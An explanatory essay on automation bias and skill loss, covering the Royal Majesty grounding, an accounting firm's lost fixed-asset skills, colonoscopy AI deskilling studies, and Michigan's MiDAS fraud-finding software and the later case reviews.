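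At 22:25 the next evening, the *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 34 hours after leaving port. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, so it had drifted off course by an average of half a mile an hour. No one was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Why the 200-metre alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had an alarm for unreliable position data, which worked as follows.

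1. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position from the ship's compass and speed log.
2. It compared this with the position from the GPS receiver.
3. If the two were within 200 metres of each other, it used the GPS position to correct the course and to restart its own calculation.
4. If they were further apart, it sounded a loud alarm and put a warning on the screens.

This comparison works if the GPS position comes from satellites. Let *p* be the last position on which the two agreed, *v* the movement since then according to the compass and speed log, and *d* the drift that those instruments miss. Then:

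- the autopilot's position = *p* + *v*
- the satellite position = *p* + *v* + *d*
- the difference = *d*

When the cable came loose, the receiver also began to calculate *p* + *v*, using the same compass and speed log. The difference between the two positions was then zero, however far the ship had drifted. The autopilot also had an alarm for straying from the planned route, but it measured the distance between the route and the reported position. The autopilot was steering to keep the reported position on the route, so this alarm did not sound either.

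Both positions came from the same instruments, so a stricter limit would not have helped. The 200-metre limit was already strict enough, because at the ship's average rate of drift, dead reckoning would be wrong by more than that within about 13 minutes.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signals to send blank data or a position that stopped changing, not dead-reckoning positions labelled as GPS. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that other equipment would recognise the mark. According to the NTSB, the industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal the switch to dead reckoning.

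Engineers can look for such faults by working out, for each component, what would happen if it failed. The NTSB concluded that this exercise would probably have exposed the weakness, though that is easier to say after an accident. The exercise does not require a person to navigate the ship in parallel, so engineers could do it even if no human benchmark existed.

The officers' manual check had the same flaw as the alarm. The master, who commanded the ship, required them to plot its position on a paper chart every hour. They did, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the marks on the chart always agreed with the screen. A check on a benefits decision has the same flaw if a benefits officer or a second AI model looks up the claimant's income in the database the software used.

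### Signs that the ship was off course

When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for about a second, no louder than a wristwatch. From then on, its display showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position. The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge. The installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The officers read coordinates from this display every hour, but all testified that they had not noticed the letters.

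There was another sign on the bridge itself, where a machine on the back wall recorded the ship's course from the GPS receiver's data. For most of the voyage it recorded courses of 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°.

Previous GPS failures had been much more obvious because the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The NTSB thought the crew had probably come to rely on the alarm to alert them to bad GPS data, so when it didn't sound, they had no reason to look for a problem. STN Atlas had warned in a manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

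As the ship approached the coast on 10 June, the officers also had evidence that did not depend on GPS.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Positions from Loran-C | The chief officer testified that they were about a mile from the GPS positions |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | He took it for that buoy without seeing it |
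| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat's radio call to a cruise ship, giving a position far from the lanes | Investigators could not confirm that the second officer heard it |
| By 21:45 | No sighting of the second buoy | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
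| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The chief officer's account of Loran-C is difficult to believe. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles from its GPS position by 17:00. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and there was no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that no one had been deliberately comparing the two systems. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed and did not use it to check GPS, so he could not learn from it that GPS had already failed.

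The radar target was a buoy, but probably the wrong one. It marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lanes and happened to appear at about the time, bearing and distance that the chief officer expected. Glare from the setting sun stopped him from identifying it by eye. Radar did not depend on GPS, but he used the GPS position to identify the target, so he lost an independent check. He then told the master that the ship had passed the buoy he expected.

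The second officer later said he had reported seeing the next buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes and not normally visible from there.

The officers could also have checked the depth of the water. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but after the grounding, investigators found it at 0 metres, the setting for harbours. At the normal setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

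### Unused checks or lost skill

At about 22:20, the ship suddenly swerved, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar, set it to a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The radar already in use had a range of only 6 miles. He checked the chart and ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

The master discovered within a few minutes that the ship was in the wrong place, using equipment that had been available throughout the voyage. He had spent 32 years at sea, and both he and the chief officer had worked for years on passenger ships built in the 1950s. For every officer on watch, this was the first ship with an integrated bridge, which links the navigation instruments in one system. The master and the chief officer therefore probably had not forgotten how to use a radar or identify a buoy.

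The second officer's case is harder to interpret. He had been a licensed officer since 1984 but had joined this ship less than six weeks before the accident. He may have understood the signs but trusted the screen more, or he may not have known what they meant. The NTSB reported no test of any officer's ability to navigate without GPS, so nobody can compare their unaided performance before and after they began using it.

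The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training on the equipment, flaws in its design and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act. It described the officers as "sailing the map display". Much like the calculator experiments, the grounding is strong evidence of automation bias but only weak evidence of deskilling.

The technical explanation is based on recorded data and on tests of the receiver after the accident. The account of what the officers noticed and thought is much less certain because it comes mainly from their testimony, and they had reasons to defend their conduct.

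If capable officers are not using their checks, the company can require them to compare two independent positions, and engineers can automate the comparison. The NTSB recommended both, along with alarms that continue until someone turns them off. If officers can no longer interpret a radar screen or a coastline, they also need practice. Bainbridge worried about how later generations of operators would manage, but this accident cannot show how a crew trained entirely on integrated bridges would have done.

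### How far a refused claim resembles a ship off course

People usually discover a navigation error eventually, because a ship runs aground or a driver arrives at the wrong address. But when a benefits system wrongly refuses a claim, the file looks much like that of someone it rightly refused. Unless the applicant appeals, the office will probably never hear about the mistake.

The ship's error also became easier to see as it grew. A difference of half a mile from Loran-C might have seemed normal, but 17 miles would not. A wrongly refused claim, however, does not become more obviously wrong after a year. Such refusals may accumulate, but the office will not see this in any single file, and its totals will look normal if the system has made the same mistake since its first day.

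Navigators can also check their position against coastlines, lights and the depth of the water. A benefits office has to look for comparable evidence, for example by asking employers about wages. Where a decision is a matter of judgement, there is no equivalent of a ship's true position to check it against.

The office does have more time than the second officer, who had only a few hours to respond to the signs around him. A claim file can wait for months, though the applicant may go without money in the meantime.

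The research on drivers is also an imperfect guide to what happens to the officers' skill. The people in the study by Topete and colleagues used GPS less in places they knew well, whether their sense of direction was good or poor, so they still got some practice at finding their own way. When an agency automates every claim, its officers have not even easy cases to practise on. They may therefore lose more skill than drivers do, but we cannot tell how much from studies of people who still drive several days a week.

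## Skill loss in an accounting firm and in colonoscopy clinics

Accountants at one firm in northern Europe left a whole task to software for seven years, and when the firm gave up the software, they could no longer do the task properly. Drivers who use satellite navigation, by contrast, still practise on roads they know. In Polish colonoscopy clinics, doctors working without AI found fewer growths than before, only months after an AI aid was introduced. In both cases, researchers could study people doing their real work without the machine instead of relying on a virtual maze.

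### Seven years of automatic tax reports

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of the accounting firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other businesses. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the company that made the software, and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers had planned to ask what accountants thought of automation, and discovered the loss of skill by chance when three experienced accountants said they were struggling without the software.

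The task was fixed-asset accounting, which deals with things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its useful life, which is called depreciation, but tax law may let the business deduct the cost faster. Suppose a machine costs 100,000. The accounts might write off 10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. The tax deductions are then 15,000 ahead of the accounts after one year and 23,750 ahead after two. Someone has to track this difference for every asset. Otherwise the accounts and the tax reports stop matching, and after several years the mismatch is hard to trace.

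Before 2008, the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. Its manufacturer updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. It worked almost flawlessly, according to the lead author's article in The Conversation.

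Over the next seven years, the accountants largely stopped following the calculations, checking the reports, or keeping up with tax law. The program could display how it had processed each asset, but they rarely looked at this. The firm sent one accountant to outside courses to learn new rules and teach them to the others, but one of the others recalled that she often stopped listening in these sessions because the program already contained the rules. Although the accountants remained legally responsible for their work, they sent reports to the tax office without examining them. If the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the program suggested.

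### Why nobody noticed the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. The program made the work easier and its results were good, so the accountants became complacent and assumed all was well without checking. They paid less attention, and their skill declined. That made the work harder to do by hand, so they had another reason to rely on the program. Their managers also became complacent because the program saved time and caused no trouble. They neither required the other accountants to attend outside training nor assessed what they knew.

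While the program was running, nobody had to do the task unaided, so the firm's results did not depend on whether anyone could. The accountants had also lost a source of correction. Before 2008, the tax office had often asked about errors and unclear entries, and its questions showed the accountants where they had gone wrong. The program nearly ended these questions. The firm rightly saw this as better work, but the improvement came from the program.

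In 2015, the firm moved all its accounting to one general system that had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets for them. The colleague who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, which the old program had recorded automatically. One accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" it did this. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's manufacturer to trace the differences and correct the reports.

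The accountants made these errors themselves, when the program was no longer in use. If the program had made the same errors in 2012, the accountants would probably have sent its report without noticing. The tax office and the clients might still have queried the figures, as they did after 2015, because their checks did not depend on the accountants' skill.

### Lost skill or skill never learned

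Nobody tested the accountants' skills before 2008 or after 2015. The evidence comes mainly from their memories, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss first-hand. Their statements agreed with their managers', and the mismatches were real, but lost skill may not be the only cause. The firm had just lost the person responsible for keeping up with the rules. It had also replaced a program with a spreadsheet without its managers fully knowing what the program did, and even skilled people can miss a step in such a change.

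Two of the four had joined around when the firm adopted the program. They knew the standard cases but had little reason to learn the difficult ones, so they had never acquired some of the skills they lacked. The evidence of deskilling is clearer for a colleague who had been at the firm for 15 years. She had extensive experience of fixed assets but felt unsure how to do the task without the program.

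The firm did recover. The accountants worked backwards from old client files to reconstruct the program's calculations, studied the law and the program's manual, and took compulsory courses. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. They could relearn the task because the manufacturer, the course teachers and the head of their own department still knew how to do it. A public agency that is the only body deciding a particular benefit may have nobody comparable to ask.

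### Four Polish clinics

Unlike the accounting study, the colonoscopy research includes a measure of performance from before the machine was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a specialist doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths and remove them. The most important growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But this measure differs from a reviewer's detection rate because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. It also falls if fewer patients have adenomas.

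*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. For a separate trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The study compared about three months before the AI arrived with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre while the doctors got used to the AI. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

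| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma found | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main result is that the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) among the 1,443 patients whose doctors worked without AI. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

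Doctors continued to find about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, per examination. This suggests that they were mainly missing less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a substantial change.

### Other explanations for the fall

The AI was not the only change between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of these examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra workload might explain the result.

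The workload may have grown less than these figures suggest, because they leave out the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing. But the suspension could also have changed the mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which would lower the rate, and more of them were men (45 per cent instead of 38), which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, adjustment cannot correct for differences missing from the records, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of the patients.

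The detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for caution. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors achieved before they had any AI, although this difference is not statistically significant. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall on all days, and the AI would make up part of the difference on the days it was on. The table fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the doctors had become less careful on all days and the AI had caught some of what they missed.

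Budzyń and colleagues included only doctors who worked in both periods. Most of them had a lower detection rate afterwards, and only four had a higher one. But the average doctor did about 42 unaided examinations before the AI arrived and 34 after, so a 10-point change in one doctor's rate could easily be chance. The objection that nobody had followed individual doctors, which some critics made and The Week's *‘Deskilling’* repeats, is therefore only partly fair. The fall was much larger among the five women, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the fourteen men, whose rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

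The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest, by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and by 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could be regression to the mean, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. But regression should also raise the rate at centres that have had an unusually bad three months, and neither of the other two improved.

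Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The paper suggests that people who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. To rule out other changes over time, it also argues that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, they were just as unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Doctors used to waiting for the marker may just search less actively when it is switched off. This explanation fits an earlier eye-tracking experiment, in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, but the Polish records do not show how long the doctors spent looking.

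Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation", in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on inspecting the whole surface of the bowel. They compare this shift to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that it would take rigorous trials to establish whether the effect was real.

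### A trial in Norway

A trial published in June 2026 found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Mori is an author of both studies.) Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma.

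| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group did detectably worse after using AI than before. The rise in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, is misleading because three of them, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, which gave the better performers more weight. The odds ratio, which takes account of which doctor did each examination, is close to 1.

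The trial is good evidence that unaided performance does not always fall after doctors use AI, but it does not rule out a moderate fall. For the experienced doctors, the interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but extends down to 0.76, which would mean a drop from 28 per cent to about 23. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors, who took about two years to complete it. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, the growths that AI is most useful for finding, so they could have missed a decline in detecting them.

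Conditions in the two countries also differed. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians spent the whole last phase without it and may have quickly regained any habit they had lost. The AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while it was on, so they had little reason to depend on it.

### Detection with the AI switched on

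A clinic might accept some decline in unaided performance if its patients do better with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one trial of 685 patients and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in another of 1,058. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials with an average gain of 8.1 percentage points.

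The gain from AI may be smaller in everyday practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports on 17,604 examinations. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of examinations with AI and 27.3 per cent of those without. AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trial patients examined without AI receive a poorer examination than they would have had before AI existed, which makes the AI look better by comparison. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 points higher than when the AI was off, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced.

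This is unlikely to account for the whole benefit in the trials. Even if every trial's comparison group had scored 6 points too low, 2.1 points of the average 8.1-point gain would remain. That assumption is extreme, because AI would have to have caused the whole fall in Poland and an equal fall for every doctor in every trial. If the trial results hold in practice, a clinic that can always use AI would probably find more adenomas with it, even if its doctors had become worse at finding them alone. Whether patients live longer is unknown. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, notes that the extra growths are mostly very small and that long-term studies of deaths are lacking.

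Doctors who no longer search for themselves are also less likely to notice the AI's mistakes. If the AI fails to mark a growth, the patient depends on the doctor to see it. Sessile serrated lesions, for example, can turn into cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and AI did not significantly improve their detection in the study of 17,604 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues did not count these lesions in their detection rate, but agreed in their reply to the letters that the fall might be larger if studies included them, because the lesions take more mental effort to find.

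### Examinations without AI

The fall to 22.4 per cent was detected only because the Polish centres kept switching the AI off for a different trial. If they had used AI for every patient after introducing it, they could have compared 28.4 per cent before with 25.3 per cent after, but would have had no later figure for unaided performance. They could not have known whether the rate had dropped because the aid was poor, the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were searching less carefully.

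Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that results measured with the aid on cannot show whether people are keeping their skill. They use an economic model to show how large the gap between aided and unaided performance could become. In one hypothetical organisation, staff and a very accurate automatic checker together detect 99.3 per cent of errors. Because the checker is so good, the organisation stops paying for practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5 per cent. A second organisation, whose checker is less accurate, keeps its staff in practice. It detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works, and its staff still detect 75.0 per cent when the checker fails. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace, but the accounting firm had a similar problem. Its reports were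 excellent for seven years but gave no indication of how its accountants would manage alone.

To detect skill loss in advance, hospitals could follow van de Sande and colleagues' advice to record results with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the AI arrived and another 820 from afterwards. Each Polish centre did about 200 in the three months before AI. At that pace, a centre that left the AI off for one patient in ten would take about ten years to collect the later examinations. A clinic that had used AI since it opened would have no earlier ones for comparison.

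Clinics could pool their results, or test doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already identified the growths. Testing on recordings would also avoid withholding a useful aid from patients. The test would measure whether a doctor can still recognise an adenoma without help, but not how carefully she searches on an ordinary working day, which may be what changed in Poland.

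## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the cases decided again

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Staff later decided more than 60,000 of the cases again and reversed about 70 per cent of the fraud findings.

### From a mismatch to a penalty

The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which also handled taxes and benefit payments. The agency bought it after the 2008 recession, when the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors had found that the agency might be overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

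Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the agency paid someone too much and that the person caused this by intentionally misstating or hiding something important. The first part is mostly a question of fact, while the second requires a judgement about what the person knew and intended. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how MiDAS handled both.

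1. MiDAS compared a person's benefits with information from employers, going back up to six years, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Another asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers.
3. If no reply arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found intentional fraud. It did the same if the person chose "I needed the money" or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied any intent.
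4. It sent notices of the finding, which the person had 30 days to appeal.
5. It then demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of twice the overpayment if that was under $500, or four times if it was more. If the person didn't pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, owed a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. The system could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. Many people also never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS put it in an online account that former claimants had little reason to check, or mailed it to their last known address, and it kept using addresses even after letters sent there had come back undelivered.

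Human adjudicators had previously investigated these mismatches and decided whether they amounted to fraud. CSG, a contractor on the project, recommended automation partly because staff thought a fraud finding was too punitive and were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance might have exposed the software's errors during parallel running, but CSG treated it as a fault that the software should correct.

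Agency staff still opened some cases, typed in handwritten replies, recorded when no reply had come, and sometimes made the fraud finding themselves. But they had to follow the same decision rules as the software, including treating a missing reply as fraud. They would make the same mistake as the software, and so their findings were not a useful human benchmark.

### A quarter's wages spread over 13 weeks

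The main fault in the cases that staff had handled was how the agency calculated wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, but people claim unemployment benefits by the week. The agency asked employers to break the quarterly total down by week, and when an employer did not, MiDAS divided it equally across the 13 weeks.

Suppose someone earns $2,600 in the first 4 weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the other 9.

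| | Weeks 1 to 4 | Weeks 5 to 13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages actually earned | $650 a week | Nothing | $2,600 |
| Wages after averaging | $200 a week | $200 a week | $2,600 |

The person now appears to have earned $200 in each of the nine weeks without work and hidden $1,800 in total. If the benefit was $300 a week and the agency reclaims all of it, the person owes $2,700 plus a penalty of $10,800.

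The quarterly total is correct, so checking totals would not reveal the error. A reviewer also can't tell from the $2,600 which weeks the person earned it in, because someone who really worked a few hours every week could have the same total. To find out, the reviewer needs the employer's weekly records or other evidence of when the person worked. A skilled officer with only the quarterly figure could do no better than the software, except by recognising that the figure was not enough.

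Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, believed this had happened to her. According to the agency, she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. It reclaimed $362 for each week, $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824. A salaried employee might also earn the same amount every week, so one such file proves little. Thousands of them would give an auditor good reason to check whether a formula had produced the figures.

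Lawson thought averaging was acceptable as a reason to investigate an overpayment, but neither fair nor impartial as the only ground for finding fraud. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.)

### What the second decisions found

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015. During 2016, staff re-decided 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. They upheld 1,462 fraud findings and overturned 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017).

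They then turned to about 28,000 cases that had involved both the computer and staff. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that by May 2017 they had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), published that August, gives the final totals, which cover only people who had not appealed.

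| Results published | How the agency had first decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | With some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The August groups total 62,784 cases. Staff reversed 43,928 of them, as MIRS News Service reported in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The reversal rate for computer-decided cases fell from 93 to 85 per cent as that group grew. If the larger group included all of the first 22,427 cases, staff reversed about three-quarters of the added cases.

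The agency stated in August that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In May, it had attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in staff-assisted cases to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were slow to do. Reviewers also reversed every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. The 93 per cent is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and some of these people may have broken the rules. It still measures error, because the law required the agency to establish intent before imposing a fraud penalty.

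### Staff involvement and the lower rate

Nobody assigned cases at random to the computer or to staff, so the gap between 93 and 47.5 per cent cannot be read as the benefit of having people involved. The Department of Labor found that the computer had decided most of the fraud cases it examined because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire, and these were the findings that reviewers always reversed.

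The difference in reversal rates could come entirely from the mix of cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers reverse every finding based on silence and 40 per cent of all others, whether the computer or staff made them. If silence accounts for 88 per cent of the computer's cases and 12 per cent of the staff's, the reversal rates are about 93 and 47 per cent, even though the staff prevented no errors. Staff may have prevented some errors, but the number cannot be worked out from the published rates.

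Even the division into two groups is unreliable. MiDAS recorded who had completed each stage of a case, and entered "batch" when it had completed the stage itself. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee opened the files and typed in some old answers, and about four hours later MiDAS closed them under the "batch" label. Another employee nevertheless swore that she had decided them herself. The agency once estimated that the computer alone had decided only 14.8 per cent of all fraud cases, but in the August totals, computer-resolved cases made up 64 per cent of those reviewed.

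### Errors that appeals would have missed

In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total. Even if every one of them had exposed an error, an estimate based on successful appeals would have missed about 90 per cent of the errors that appeals and the review found together.

The share of appeals that succeeded was much closer to the true error rate. Michigan's auditor general found that only 8 per cent of appeals over computer-determined fraud ended with the finding affirmed. Judges dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency. If every outcome except an affirmed finding counts as an error, the error rate was 92 per cent. At that rate, about 57,800 of the 62,784 cases that nobody appealed would have been reversed, nearly 14,000 more than staff reversed.

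This rate overstated the share of all findings that were wrong, perhaps because people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. The agency also pointed out that appeal hearings often bring out facts it did not have. But the rate would have been a clear warning, because an organisation whose findings are upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals has good reason to check a sample of the cases that nobody contested.

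Few people appealed, but the rest did not necessarily accept the findings. Some learned of them after the 30 days to appeal had passed, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. But undelivered notices do not explain every case. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and Cahoo admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails.

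Confessions were not reliable evidence of guilt either. Cole and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, both admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during bankruptcy proceedings. A bankrupt person may agree to such terms to settle a debt, even if the original finding was wrong.

### Twenty, forty or forty-four thousand

Journalists and officials have published different figures for MiDAS's false fraud accusations, mainly because some counted cases and others counted people.

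- **20,000** comes from the 20,965 findings overturned in the first review. The Associated Press described them as at least 20,000 people, but they are cases, and one person could have several.
- **40,000** comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It was the approximate number of residents whose 50,000 cases were under review in February 2017, including people whose findings staff later upheld. Carr gives it as the number wrongly accused.
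- **44,000** is the rounded number of cases reversed by August 2017. The headline of WMUK's *State Unemployment Fraud Review Vindicates Almost 44,000* (2017) makes them sound like people.

The agency put the number of people at 49,910. The District Court's opinion gives a larger figure, 67,740 individuals, from a state spreadsheet. The spreadsheet probably listed cases rather than individuals, because the agency's 62,784 cases without an appeal and 4,955 cases resolved on appeal add up to 67,739. If reversed findings were spread among the 49,910 people in the same way as all findings, the 43,928 reversals affected roughly 35,000 people.

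### Warnings before and after August 2015

MiDAS decided fraud cases for 22 months. Several people warned the agency during that time, but the best-known official criticism came after the agency had stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency and its former director | Advised against the decision rules for fraud |
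| April 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | Sued state officials in federal court |
| July 2015 | Michigan's auditor general | Criticised the handling of undelivered mail |
| August 2015 | Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants | Said publicly that most of the accused were innocent |
| August 2015 | Agency staff | Told the director that the system found fraud too often |
| November 2015 | US Department of Labor | Found that the agency had broken federal law in six ways |
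| February and April 2016 | Michigan's auditor general | Published the appeal results, then criticised unexplained accusations |
| December 2016 | Congressman Sander Levin | Called for a review of every case |

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings after the staff warnings. The lawsuit was four months old by then and may also have influenced her. She did not accept that the practice was unlawful. When a Labor Department official told her in September 2015 that an automated system could not determine fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

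Part of the delay came from the process itself, because the state began collecting money only after the appeal period, often months or years later. Some claimants said they first heard of the accusation when their tax refund disappeared. By April 2015, however, the backlog of appeals made the problem easy to see. More than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

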